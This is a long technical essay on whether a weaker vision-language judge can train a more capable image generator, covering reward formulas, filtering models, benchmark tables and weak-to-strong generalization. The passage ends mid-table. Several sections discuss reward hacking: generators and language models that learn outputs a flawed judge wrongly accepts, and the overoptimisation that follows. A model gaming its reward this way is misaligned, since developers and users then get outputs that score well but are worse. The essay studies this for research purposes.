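# Whether a weaker vision-language judge can supervise a more capable image generator

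## How a model's verdict trains an image generator, and what "weaker" means

An image generator is a model that makes or edits a picture according to a written instruction. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers now often use a VLM to train a generator. The VLM receives the generator's picture along with the instruction and gives a verdict, and training changes the generator so that later pictures get better verdicts. A VLM in this role is called a judge, and the number computed from its verdict is the reward.

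A weaker judge is easy to trust while the generator makes coarse mistakes, but becomes doubtful once the remaining mistakes are small, such as a wrong letter in a line of text, and the judge overlooks them. One view is that the generator then stops improving. Another is that it can keep improving past its judge, and a third is that the problem lies in how people question and train judges. Choosing between these views requires knowing how the judge's verdict trains the generator and in what respect the judge is supposed to be weaker.

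### From noise to a picture, and from a picture to a score

Most current generators start with random noise and turn it into a picture over dozens of small steps. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes how developers train flow-matching models, one common family. They mix a training image x₀ with noise x₁ to get (1 − s)x₀ + s·x₁, where s is the proportion of noise. From this mixture and the caption, the network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate a picture, the trained model starts at pure noise and follows its predictions in reverse.

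This teaches a generator what pictures with a given caption tend to look like. No step checks whether the finished picture has the four cups specified in the caption. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives this missing check as the reason for a further training stage, in which a judge's scores stand in for human preferences.

Some judges return only a score, while others write an analysis first. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a judge of the second kind for image editing in *EditScore*. It gives one mark for whether the edit follows the instruction and leaves the rest of the picture alone, and another for how clean and natural the image looks. The final score is the geometric mean of the two, so a high mark on one cannot make up for a near-zero mark on the other.

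### How the score changes the generator

The simplest method is filtering. The generator makes many images for a prompt, the judge scores them, and developers fine-tune the generator on the best ones. Lee and colleagues mention a method, MI-Tune, that keeps the best of 50 images for each prompt. Its scores come from the generator's own noise predictions, not a VLM, but the procedure is the same whatever the source of the scores. Filtering without fine-tuning is best-of-N selection, which gives the user a better image but doesn't change the generator.

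Training on preference pairs uses the rejected images that filtering discards. The judge compares two images for the same prompt and marks one as preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, then raises the probability of the preferred image relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the generator. Developers can instead fit a separate reward model to the pairs, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that image A is preferred to image B at σ(s_A − s_B), where s_A and s_B are the images' scores and σ maps their difference to a value between 0 and 1.

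In reinforcement learning (RL), the generator makes a batch of images, the judge scores them, training makes higher-scoring images more likely, and the updated generator makes the next batch. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) credits Flow-GRPO with the first success of the now dominant version of RL in image generation. Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%, and accuracy on lettering from 59% to 92%. Object detectors and character-recognition software supplied the rewards for those two results, so they are not direct evidence for VLM judges.

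Flow-GRPO makes a group of G images for the same prompt and computes for each one its group advantage, the image's reward minus the mean reward of the group:

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_G) / G

Suppose four pictures of a shop sign score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7, so the advantages are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Training makes the steps that led to the first picture more likely and the steps that led to the last one less likely. A penalty limits how far the generator drifts from its starting point. Luo and colleagues used larger groups of 12 images, and Lee and colleagues used 16.

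Lee and colleagues conclude that only the differences between rewards for images of the same prompt matter. A judge that scores every image 0.3 too high does no harm, because subtracting the mean reward removes the excess. But if the judge gives a correctly spelled sign and a misspelled one the same score, the generator learns nothing about spelling from them, however sensible that score seems on its own.

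Many versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as in the formula in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026). (Flow-GRPO's own code, according to Lee and colleagues, uses the standard deviation of the whole batch.) If four images score 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the best image an advantage of 1.41, the same as the best image gets in the example above, where the gaps were twenty times as wide. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this "illusory advantage". The effect is strongest when the judge rates all the images in a group about equally, because small random variations in the scores then count as much as real differences would.

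### What "weaker" can mean

Parameter count, which is often what people mean by a "weaker" judge, is a poor guide to how well a model judges images. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of images that people had ranked. On text-to-image pairs, the VLM Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with people 64.1% of the time, and a model from the same family with 235 billion parameters agreed 62.0% of the time. The second model uses only 22 billion of its parameters at once, so it is unclear which of the two should count as larger. Size does help when other things are equal. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, general models from a single family scored 43.2%, 56.3% and 62.1% as they grew from 7 to 32 to 72 billion parameters. But a 7-billion-parameter judge from that family, with further training in assessing edits, scored 65.9%.

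"Weaker" can also mean that the judge cannot generate images, since many VLMs produce only text. This matters little, because the judge only has to evaluate images during training, and a person can spot a misspelled shop sign without being able to paint one.

The generator learns from the judge only through its verdicts, and the group advantage depends only on differences in score, so a fault affects training only if the judge scores images with it lower than images without it. In the sense that matters here, a judge is weaker than the generator when it misses faults in some skill that the generator has largely learned to avoid.

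A judge can be weak in this sense at one skill and not at another. Luo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with human experts on overall quality in 78.9% of pairs when the edit changed or extracted a background, but in only 52.9% when the edit fell into an "advanced" group of text changes, pose changes, portrait retouching and mixed requests. Because that group covers more than text, the lower figure does not measure how well the judge reads, but it does show how much one judge's accuracy can vary between tasks. General judges are also better at telling whether an edit was carried out than whether the rest of the picture stayed the same, which requires close comparison of two images. GPT-5 scored 77.7% on the first and 66.9% on the second.

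Training data partly explains why judges are weak on lettering. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the preference data they had gathered to train a judge and found rendered text in only 6.45% of the text-to-image examples, while portraits and realistic photographs made up a large share. A judge trained on such a mixture sees many faces and whole objects but few letters. Lettering faults are also smaller, since a missing letter changes a few strokes while a missing dog changes a large part of the picture. Developers have responded with separate reward models for separate skills, and *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) mentions RealGen for photorealism and TextPecker for lettering.

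Generators are just as uneven. Lee and colleagues measured a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that others had trained with a reward for lettering. The training raised its lettering score from 0.63 to 0.92, but its GenEval score only from 0.69 to 0.70. A judge and a generator therefore have to be compared skill by skill rather than as wholes.

### A filtering model with numbers

A small calculation makes the relation between the two precise. In this example, every image is either correct or faulty. The judge's true pass rate t is the share of correct images it accepts, and its false pass rate f is the share of faulty images it accepts. The generator is right on 60% of its images, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.4.

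Out of 100 images, 60 are correct and 40 are faulty. The judge passes 48 of the correct images and 16 of the faulty ones. Its verdict is right for the 48 correct images it passes and the 24 faulty ones it rejects, so its accuracy is 72%. But of the 64 images it passes, 48 (75%) are correct. If developers retrain the generator on these 64 images and its output matches them, 75% of its images will be correct.

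For any starting share p of correct images, the share after one round is

p′ = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, since one round multiplies the odds of a correct image by t/f. Here the odds go from 60:40 to 120:40, or from 1.5 to 3. The gain depends on the ratio of the two rates, and the judge's overall accuracy can be a very poor guide to it. A very strict judge with t = 0.3 and f = 0.05 gives the right verdict on only 56% of the same 100 images, because it rejects most of the good ones. It passes 18 correct images and 2 faulty ones, so 90% of the images it passes are correct, but it discards four images in five.

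This model assumes that the generator comes to match the images that passed. Real fine-tuning may fall short of that, most obviously when the generator cannot yet perform the skill reliably and the passed images are lucky draws. The model also uses a single f for all faults, which obscures the case most important to the dispute.

Suppose 20 of the 40 faulty images have a missing object and the other 20 have a misspelled word. The judge catches every missing object, so f = 0 for that fault, but accepts misspelled images as often as correct ones, so f = 0.8 = t. The average f is still 0.4, so 64 images still pass and 75% of them are correct. But the 16 faulty images that pass are now all misspelled, and misspelling has risen from 20% of the images to 25%. There are three correct images for every misspelled one both before and after the filter. A fault with t = f is an invisible error, and filtering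 doesn't change the ratio of correct images to images with that fault.

### Three claims inside "the judge caps quality"

The phrase can mean that the generator cannot become more accurate than the judge. This is not true in general, since in the example a judge that is right 72% of the time yields a generator that is right 75% of the time. The first percentage is the share of correct verdicts and the second is the share of correct pictures, and there is no reason why the first should bound the second. The judge's accuracy also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect images it sees. With the same t and f, it would be right 78% of the time on a batch in which 90% of the images are correct.

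The phrase can also mean that progress stops at the faults the judge cannot detect. This is a claim about particular errors, and it can hold even when the claim about accuracy fails. In the split example, the generator becomes more accurate than the judge but learns nothing about spelling. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a score compresses many qualities into one number, so outputs of quite different quality can end up with the same score. They add that a model trained on another model's verdicts inherits that model's blind spots.

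Stalling does not imply that further training makes the images worse. In the filtering model, the share of correct images can fall only if faulty images pass more often than correct ones. That requires a fault that makes the judge more likely to pass an image, such as an unnatural gloss that it mistakes for quality. Wang and colleagues explain how training could find such faults even if they were rare at the start. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual outputs on which the judge had little training, and superficial signs of quality can dominate the score for those outputs. The stage at which the score still rises while true quality falls is called overoptimisation.

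The three claims need different evidence. If a generator is more accurate than its judge, that refutes the claim about accuracy but not the other two. The claim about undetected faults is supported if a generator never learns to spell under a judge that cannot read, but that result gives no reason to expect decline.

### How accurate judges are now

Researchers usually test a judge on pairs of images that people have ranked, and count how often the judge prefers the same image as people do. This agreement rate is neither t nor f, but it depends on both. Suppose the judge in the filtering model sees one correct image and one faulty one, and can only pass or fail each. It passes only the correct image in 48% of cases, only the faulty one in 8%, and gives both the same verdict in the remaining 44%. It would score 48% on a test that counts ties as misses, which looks worse than chance, but 70%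 on a test that splits ties evenly. Counting ties as misses is probably why some judges in published tables score below 50%.

Kan and colleagues tested their specialised judges, RubricRM, on two benchmarks. Multimodal RewardBench 2, by Hu and colleagues, has 1,000 pairs for text-to-image generation and 1,000 for editing. EditReward-Bench, by Luo and colleagues, has 3,072 preference pairs for editing, drawn from the outputs of 11 editing models.

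| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image | Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | EditReward-Bench, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | – |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.1% | 64.6% | 62.1% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% | 75.4% | 85.6% |

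Hu and colleagues report human agreement above 90% on their pairs, so the best judges in the table still have much room to improve. However, the pairs are harder than average, because they had nine VLMs vote on every pair beforehand and discarded those on which at least 90% of the votes agreed. The general-purpose models in the table also date from 2025, and their successors may well do better.

The columns are not directly comparable, because results depend on how the judge is shown the images. Some tests show it both images at once. Others, such as *CheckDistill* (2026), have it score each image alone and then compare the two numbers. When *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) scored the editing images of Multimodal RewardBench 2 one at a time, GPT-5 dropped from 73.8% to 61.9%, while the paper's own specialised judge reached 69.3%. That judge scored 85.1% on EditReward-Bench.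 On the same benchmark, *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general model without special training, which scored 83.7% when it saw both images and 58.3% when it scored them singly.

Two benchmarks are called EditReward-Bench, so their scores are easy to confuse. One is by Luo and colleagues, and the other is from the makers of a judge called EditReward. RubricRM scores 85.6% on the first and 46.4% on the second. The second also includes rankings of three and four images, where scores drop sharply. The improved judge in *DuplexBridge* (2026) gets 61.0% with two images, 43.5% with three and 15.8% with four.

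RL only compares pictures from the same generator, so the most relevant figures for training are probably those from Hu and colleagues, who report same-generator and different-generator pairs separately. When the two text-to-image pictures came from different generators, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 79.7% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 71.0%. When both came from the same generator, agreement fell to 70.4% for Gemini and 59.1% for Qwen.

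## The view that a generator cannot improve beyond what its judge can see

A judge that agrees with people on only 59% or 70% of same-generator pairs must often give a better and a worse image similar scores. Several groups that build visual reward models regard this as the main limit on generators. Luo and colleagues call the lack of a suitable reward function the "primary obstacle" to RL for image editing. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) write in *PromptEcho* that the quality of the reward signal "remains the bottleneck" for text-to-image models, and *RationalRewards* (2026) describes RL as "bottlenecked by the quality of the reward model". *RewardDance* (2025) emphasizes the size of the reward model, reporting that large ones keep their scores varied during RL.

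All four papers introduce a new kind of reward, so their authors have a reason to stress that the reward is a bottleneck. That claim is also weaker than saying the judge caps the generator. It means that a better reward would give a better generator, which could be true even of a generator already more accurate than its judge. The strict view is that training on a judge's verdicts cannot remove a fault the judge doesn't detect. Most of the support for this view comes from theory and from experiments on text and code.

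### The argument from equal rewards

RL responds only to differences in reward within a group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of language models trained with imperfect checkers, notes that a group with identical rewards gives no gradient, so the model learns nothing from it.

If the judge cannot tell a misspelled sign from a correct one, its scores do not push the generator towards correct spelling. Scores for single images still vary, so a misspelled sign sometimes outscores a correct one, but the opposite happens equally often and the two effects cancel over many groups. Meanwhile, training removes the faults that the judge does detect, so misspellings make up a growing share of the faults that remain.

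*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a mathematical version for language models. It sorts outputs into recurring correct and incorrect kinds and finds that the drift in the share of incorrect outputs depends only on t − f. Incorrect outputs die out if the difference is positive and take over if it is negative. If it is zero, training favors neither kind. The model uses a single t and f for all errors. Applied to each fault separately, it yields the strict view, because an invisible error is defined as one for which t = f.

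In the filtering model, suppose 60% of a generator's images are correct, 30% have faults the judge can see and 10% have faults it can't. The judge passes 20% of the images with visible faults and 80% of all the others. Out of 100 images, it passes 48 correct ones, 6 with visible faults and 8 with invisible faults, so about 77% of the images that pass are correct. Each further round cuts the ratio of visibly faulty images to correct ones to a quarter of its previous value, but there are still six correct images for every one with an invisible fault.

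| Rounds of filtering | Correct | Visible faults | Invisible faults | Judge's accuracy on this batch | Share of all faulty images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 74% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 77% | 10% | 13% | 72% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 83% | 3% | 14% | 72% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 85% | 1% | 14% | 71% | 0.77 |
| Limit | 86% | 0% | 14% | 71% | 0.80 |

The limit is 6/7, or about 86%. The judge was right on only 74% of the first batch, so the generator overtakes it after one round but still cannot exceed the limit. The judge never changes, but its accuracy drops slightly and its overall false pass rate more than doubles, because the faults that remain are the ones it cannot detect.

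Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues prove the general result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). They study a generator that developers repeatedly retrain on images that a reward favours. Its output converges to the starting distribution restricted to the images with the highest reward. In the example, correct images and images with faults the judge cannot see share the highest pass rate, so both remain in their original proportion of 60 to 10. The proof assumes that the generator can match any distribution exactly. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) reaches the same limit when individual preferences don't vary.

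Making more images doesn't solve the problem. If a user of the example generator draws images until one passes, that image is correct 77% of the time, however many draws the user allows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument for programs that have to pass unit tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics, where the gap between automatically and manually measured accuracy persisted at every number of samples.

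### Experiments in which training stalled

The clearest demonstration is an arithmetic experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models still gave, so almost all answers earned the full reward, and accuracy stalled below the level the models reached with a correct checker. Moderate random errors in the checker slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy.

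In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on 500 handwritten digits, which are very simple images. They then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a separate network, the judge, rated most realistic. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower. The best run reached 21.17, while a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real digits reached 17.56. With judges trained on fewer real digits, quality plateaued earlier or even declined. Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau only partly to the limits of what the judge could detect. They also attribute it to the tiny starting set and to the judge rejecting the harder kinds of digit too often.

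Neither experiment used a VLM judge, but the shift in the last column of the table also appears with model-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also reports that stronger generators' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. These figures compare different generators, so they don't show the shift happening within one training run.

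### Whether skill carries over from visible to invisible faults

The argument assumes that training can remove one of a generator's faults and leave another. But the same network draws the objects and the letters, so an update that makes it follow the prompt more closely might improve both. If half of the invisible faults in the example have the same cause as the visible ones, and removing that cause makes those images correct, the ratio of correct images to images with invisible faults goes from 60:10 to 65:5, and the limit rises from 86% to 93%.

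People who hold the strict view can accept that correcting faults the judge can see also corrects some it can't. This carry-over raises the limit on improvement but doesn't remove it, because hidden faults with separate causes remain. It also ends once the judge sees no more faults to penalise, since the generator then stops changing in any useful direction. Only experiments can show how much carry-over occurs, and the existing results are mixed.

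Liu and colleagues trained two generators on long, general captions with a reward from Qwen3-VL-32B. The training did not target lettering, but on TIIFBench, a test of how well images follow instructions, the lettering score for short prompts rose from 93.2 to 99.1 for one generator and from 95.5 to 99.1 for the other. This probably doesn't show a generator improving beyond what its judge can see, because Qwen3-VL can read. The reward was the probability it gave to the original caption after seeing the picture, so if a caption quoted a sign, a misspelling would usually have lowered the reward. The test was also scored by a VLM, GPT-4o, so the scores would not have reflected errors that VLMs in general overlook.

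Lee and colleagues' measurements of a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with a reward for lettering support the view. The model improved greatly at lettering but hardly at all at objects, counts, colours and positions, even though it had plenty of room to improve at them. The reward didn't depend on those other skills. This is only one run, and improvement might spread more easily between skills that have more in common than lettering and counting may have, such as drawing hands and drawing feet.

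The most careful test of carry-over is in code. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same small model on the same 250 programming tasks with two different rewards. One reward used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which accept certain wrong programs every time. The other used roughly a hundred extra tests per task. After 400 steps, Zhang scored both versions on new tasks with the extra tests. The version trained with the stricter reward led by only 0.20 percentage points, with an estimated upper bound of 0.75.

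This fits poorly with the strict view, which predicts a clear advantage for the better checker. It fits carry-over, because what the model learned from three tests worked almost as well on a hundred. But the wrong programs that the weak tests rewarded persisted. Their share stayed flat in two model families, roughly as the strict view predicts, and declined in a third. An audit in the first family also found that only about half of the supposedly wrong programs were really wrong, so the weak tests had missed fewer errors than it seemed. Zhang limits the findings to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 steps, and a stricter reward may well help later, once the easier errors are gone.

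### What pretraining and real images can supply

The limit of 86% depends on the generator as well as the judge, because it follows from the starting ratio of 60 correct images to 10 with faults the judge cannot see. If better pretraining had left only 2 images with such faults, the same judge would take the generator to 60/62, or about 97%. Similarly, a judge that cannot read is harmless if the generator already spells almost perfectly and the judge's verdicts don't favour misspellings. Two generators trained with the same judge can therefore reach very different levels of accuracy.

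Developers can also keep adding real images during training. Suppose the generator has reached its limit, and a fifth of the training images in each round are real and free of faults. If the generator matches this mixture, its rate of invisible faults falls by a fifth each round, from 14.3% to 11.4% and then to 9.1%. The judge contributes nothing to this improvement. Ferbach and colleagues prove a less optimistic result for mixtures of real and selected images. They show that the expected reward rises above its starting level and the generator stays within a bounded distance of the reference data.

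The reply is that the generator had already learned from a great many real images before the judge came in, and 10% of its pictures still had these faults, so more of the same data may not fix them. If it does, the improvement comes from the real images, and the claim about the judge's verdicts stands. I think this reply works, but it narrows the claim that the generator cannot improve to the claim that the reward cannot improve it in this respect.

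Real images can also be used to train the reward model. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) argues that existing reward models "capture only limited aspects of image quality". It trains a reward network to distinguish reference images from the generator's own, then trains the generator on that network's scores. Holders of the strict view would call this a change of judge, since the new network can penalise a fault because it has learned to detect it.

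A skill can improve even when the reward contains no information about it, which bears on the premise that only differences in reward matter. Zhang cites work in which purely random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics benchmark, through a side effect of how the RL algorithm limits its updates. Random rewards cannot indicate which images are correct, so there is no general reason to expect this side effect to reduce any particular fault. But if spelling accuracy rose under a judge that cannot read, researchers would need a comparison run before crediting the judge.

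### Invisible faults and faint ones

Exact equality between t and f is probably rare. A VLM may pass misspelled images slightly less often than correct ones even when it cannot identify the error. If it passes them at a rate of 0.78 instead of 0.80, the odds of a correct image against a misspelled one grow by about 2.6% per round, and in principle the 86% limit disappears. But halving the ratio of misspelled to correct images takes about 27 rounds, whereas one round cuts the visible faults to a quarter. The difference of 0.02 in pass rates is also hard to distinguish from chance, since it takes about 3,300 verdicts on each kind of image before it is twice its standard error.

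Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a language model trains slowly when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs it is likely to produce, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the rewards at the start of training, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times longer. They also prove that the same reward model can separate one generator's outputs well and another's hardly at all. A judge that worked for a coarse generator may therefore give little guidance to its improved successor.

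A judge can weakly detect some faults that it seems to miss. Luo and colleagues run their judge several times on the same edit and average the scores. This raises its accuracy, and their largest judge then beats GPT-5 on their benchmark. Liu and colleagues found that when Qwen3-VL-32B was asked to write down a score, it often gave the same one to every image for a prompt. A generator trained on those scores did slightly worse than the version without this training, winning 28.0% of comparisons and losing 31.3%. But the same VLM's caption probabilities made a useful reward, so identical scores don't prove that a VLM has no information about how images differ.

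Averaging verdicts reduces only errors that vary from one verdict to the next, and many errors of VLM judges don't. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a VLM chose the best of several images, and another VLM then passed many of the chosen images that people rejected. The paper repeated the check with a judge from a different family, which was also too lenient. Its error was smaller and was clear in only one of two comparisons with people, at 5.8 points with an interval from 1.0 to 10.6. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges together are worth about two independent votes. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, adding more judges that share blind spots can even make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted.

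Longer reasoning didn't consistently help VLM judges either when *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tested them on images with deliberately introduced faults. The judges failed most often where the task required fine detail, combinations of several elements or physical plausibility. The paper warns that rewards from such judges "may fail to penalize critical errors". For a developer with a fixed budget, a fault that would take thousands of rounds to remove is effectively the same as one the judge can't see, so the strict view can hold in practice even if it is false in theory.

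### What would refute it

The view can be tested by tracking the ratio of correct images to images with one particular fault that the judge cannot detect. A rise in the overall share of correct images doesn't refute the view, even if the generator becomes more accurate than its judge. The strict view would be wrong for that fault if people examined the generator's own images, found that the judge passed images with the fault as often as correct ones, and then saw the ratio rise far above its starting value during training. In the example, the ratio would have to rise well above six to one. The run would also have to exclude new real images, and a parallel run with random rewards would have to show no such rise.

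The argument would remain intact but be unimportant if a second judge, differing from the first only in detecting the fault, produced no better a generator even after long training. The first judge's failure to detect the fault would then evidently not have been what held the generator back. Zhang's 0.20 points, from small code models, are an early hint of this. A comparable experiment with an image generator would need two judges that are equally good at everything except, say, spelling.

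## The view that a generator can surpass its judge

People who think a generator can surpass its judge usually have in mind faults that the judge catches only some of the time. Many faults are of this kind. A judge may miss a wrong letter in one picture and catch it in the next, whereas training against a judge that never detects a fault doesn't teach the generator to avoid it. They make three arguments, each of which could hold without the others: training averages out a judge's occasional mistakes, strong models have learned from weaker models' labels and ended up more accurate than those labels, and checking a picture takes less skill than making one.

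### Random mistakes average out

In the filtering model with 60% of images correct at the start, t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, each round doubles the odds of a correct image if these rates apply to every fault and the judge's mistakes are random. The share of correct images rises from 60% to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96% over four rounds, and tends to 100%. The judge's own accuracy can never exceed 80%, because it keeps rejecting a fifth of the correct images. After two rounds, 86% of the generator's images are correct, while the judge classifies only 77% of them correctly.

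The same reasoning works for RL. If the judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a generator that is right on a share p of its images earns an average reward of

pt + (1 − p)f = f + (t − f)p

Whenever t exceeds f, the expected reward rises with p and is highest when every image is correct. In the example, it rises from 0.64 to 0.8. One wrong verdict can push the generator in the wrong direction, but a group of verdicts rarely does. In a group of 16 images, half correct, the faulty images get the higher average reward only about 2% of the time.

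Filtering with a less discerning judge achieves a similar result more slowly. With f = 0.7, it takes 19 rounds to reach 95%, compared with four rounds to reach 96% when f = 0.4.

All this holds only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to anything else the generator can vary. Suppose all 40 faulty images in the first batch are misspelled signs, 30 in plain lettering and 10 in ornate lettering. The judge passes 20% of the plain misspelled signs and all of the ornate misspelled signs, so the average f is still 0.4. It passes 80% of correct signs in either style.

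| Rounds of filtering | Judge's accuracy, random mistakes | Correct images, random mistakes | Correct images, mistakes tied to ornate lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 77% | 86% | 77% |
| 3 | 78% | 92% | 75% |
| 4 | 79% | 96% | 71% |
| Limit | 80% | 100% | 0% |

A developer who checked the generator after one round could not tell these two judges apart. In the last column, ornate misspelled signs pass more often than correct signs, so they eventually dominate the generator's output.

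Experiments with text show both outcomes. Random errors did little lasting harm in the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025), Simonds, Lopez and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on the verdicts of a fixed copy of itself. On simple integration problems, the judge accepted about 10% of incorrect answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. The model still improved steadily on both training and test problems, although the rate of wrong acceptances gradually rose during training.

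In the same paper, Simonds and colleagues trained the model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and tried four versions of the judge's instructions. With all four, the judge at first got better at rejecting wrong answers. With three of them, the model then found kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepted, and the judge's rejection rate dropped sharply. With the fourth and most explicit version, the model improved by about 20% over its starting point, as much as it did when a program checked the arithmetic. The judge was the same model throughout, so its size cannot explain the difference. The results differed because the judge's mistakes followed a pattern that the generator could find under some instructions but not others.

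For image judges, the main worry is the pattern of their errors. VLM judges often repeat their own mistakes and make the same mistakes as other VLMs, so at least part of their error isn't random. The argument from averaging therefore shows that a judge with a high error rate can be good enough, but it doesn't establish that a particular judge is.

### Students that outdo their teachers

A model trained on labels with systematic errors can also learn to avoid some of those errors. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the labels. The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper that studied whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

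The experiment has three steps. The researchers train the small model, the teacher, on correct labels and have it label new examples. They train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels. Finally they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered is

(student − teacher) / (large model trained on correct labels − teacher)

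If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that encouraged the student to be confident in its own predictions. Results were "particularly poor" for reward modelling, which here meant predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Even the best method left the student far from what it achieved with correct labels. An image judge also predicts preferences, so this task is the closest of theirs to the present question.

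Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to the student's pretraining, which already covered most of these tasks, so the labels only have to indicate which task the student should perform. They don't attribute the gains to averaging, and they point out that a weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes those errors much harder to correct than uniform noise.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound on how good the student must be. Let E(a, b) be the mean squared difference between the outputs of a and b. Then

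E(student, truth) ≤ E(teacher, truth) − E(student, teacher)

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student disagrees with the teacher by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the function nearest to the teacher's from those the student can represent. If the student can also represent the true function, then the teacher, the student and the truth form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student, and the bound follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The student therefore copies only the part of the teacher's error that it can represent.

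The theorem assumes that the outputs are numbers scored by squared error, that the student can represent the true function, and that training finds the exact minimum. It also assumes that the student's set of functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network. A second theorem covers a student that can only approximately represent the true function and a limited number of examples, but it adds error terms. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. They note that convexity often fails in practice, and they replace that assumption by blending k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

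A student flexible enough to reproduce every label would agree with its teacher completely, so the guaranteed gain would be zero. A forum post with the same name as the original paper, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos and so learns something close to the corrected text. According to the post, this should break down with a very strong student and a very weak teacher, because at some point the student can learn the errors too. For classification, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the student's error can be lower than the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between student and teacher. Training is designed to reduce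 that disagreement, so they warn that too much training can undo the gain.

### Image classifiers and shifts in the data

Image classifiers also show weak-to-strong generalization. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained students on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, using only a weaker network's predictions as labels. The table gives the results of their own training method, which weighs the teacher's label against the student's prediction according to how confident each network is. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies.

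| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student, teacher's labels | Student, correct labels | Gap, in points | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1, WRN-40-2 | 72.4% | 76.7% | 77.2% | 4.8 | 89% |
| ShuffleNet-V2, ResNet32×4 | 74.4% | 79.0% | 79.9% | 5.5 | 84% |
| ShuffleNet-V1, ResNet32×4 | 72.4% | 78.5% | 79.9% | 7.5 | 81% |
| MobileNet-V2, VGG13 | 66.9% | 72.9% | 75.3% | 8.4 | 72% |
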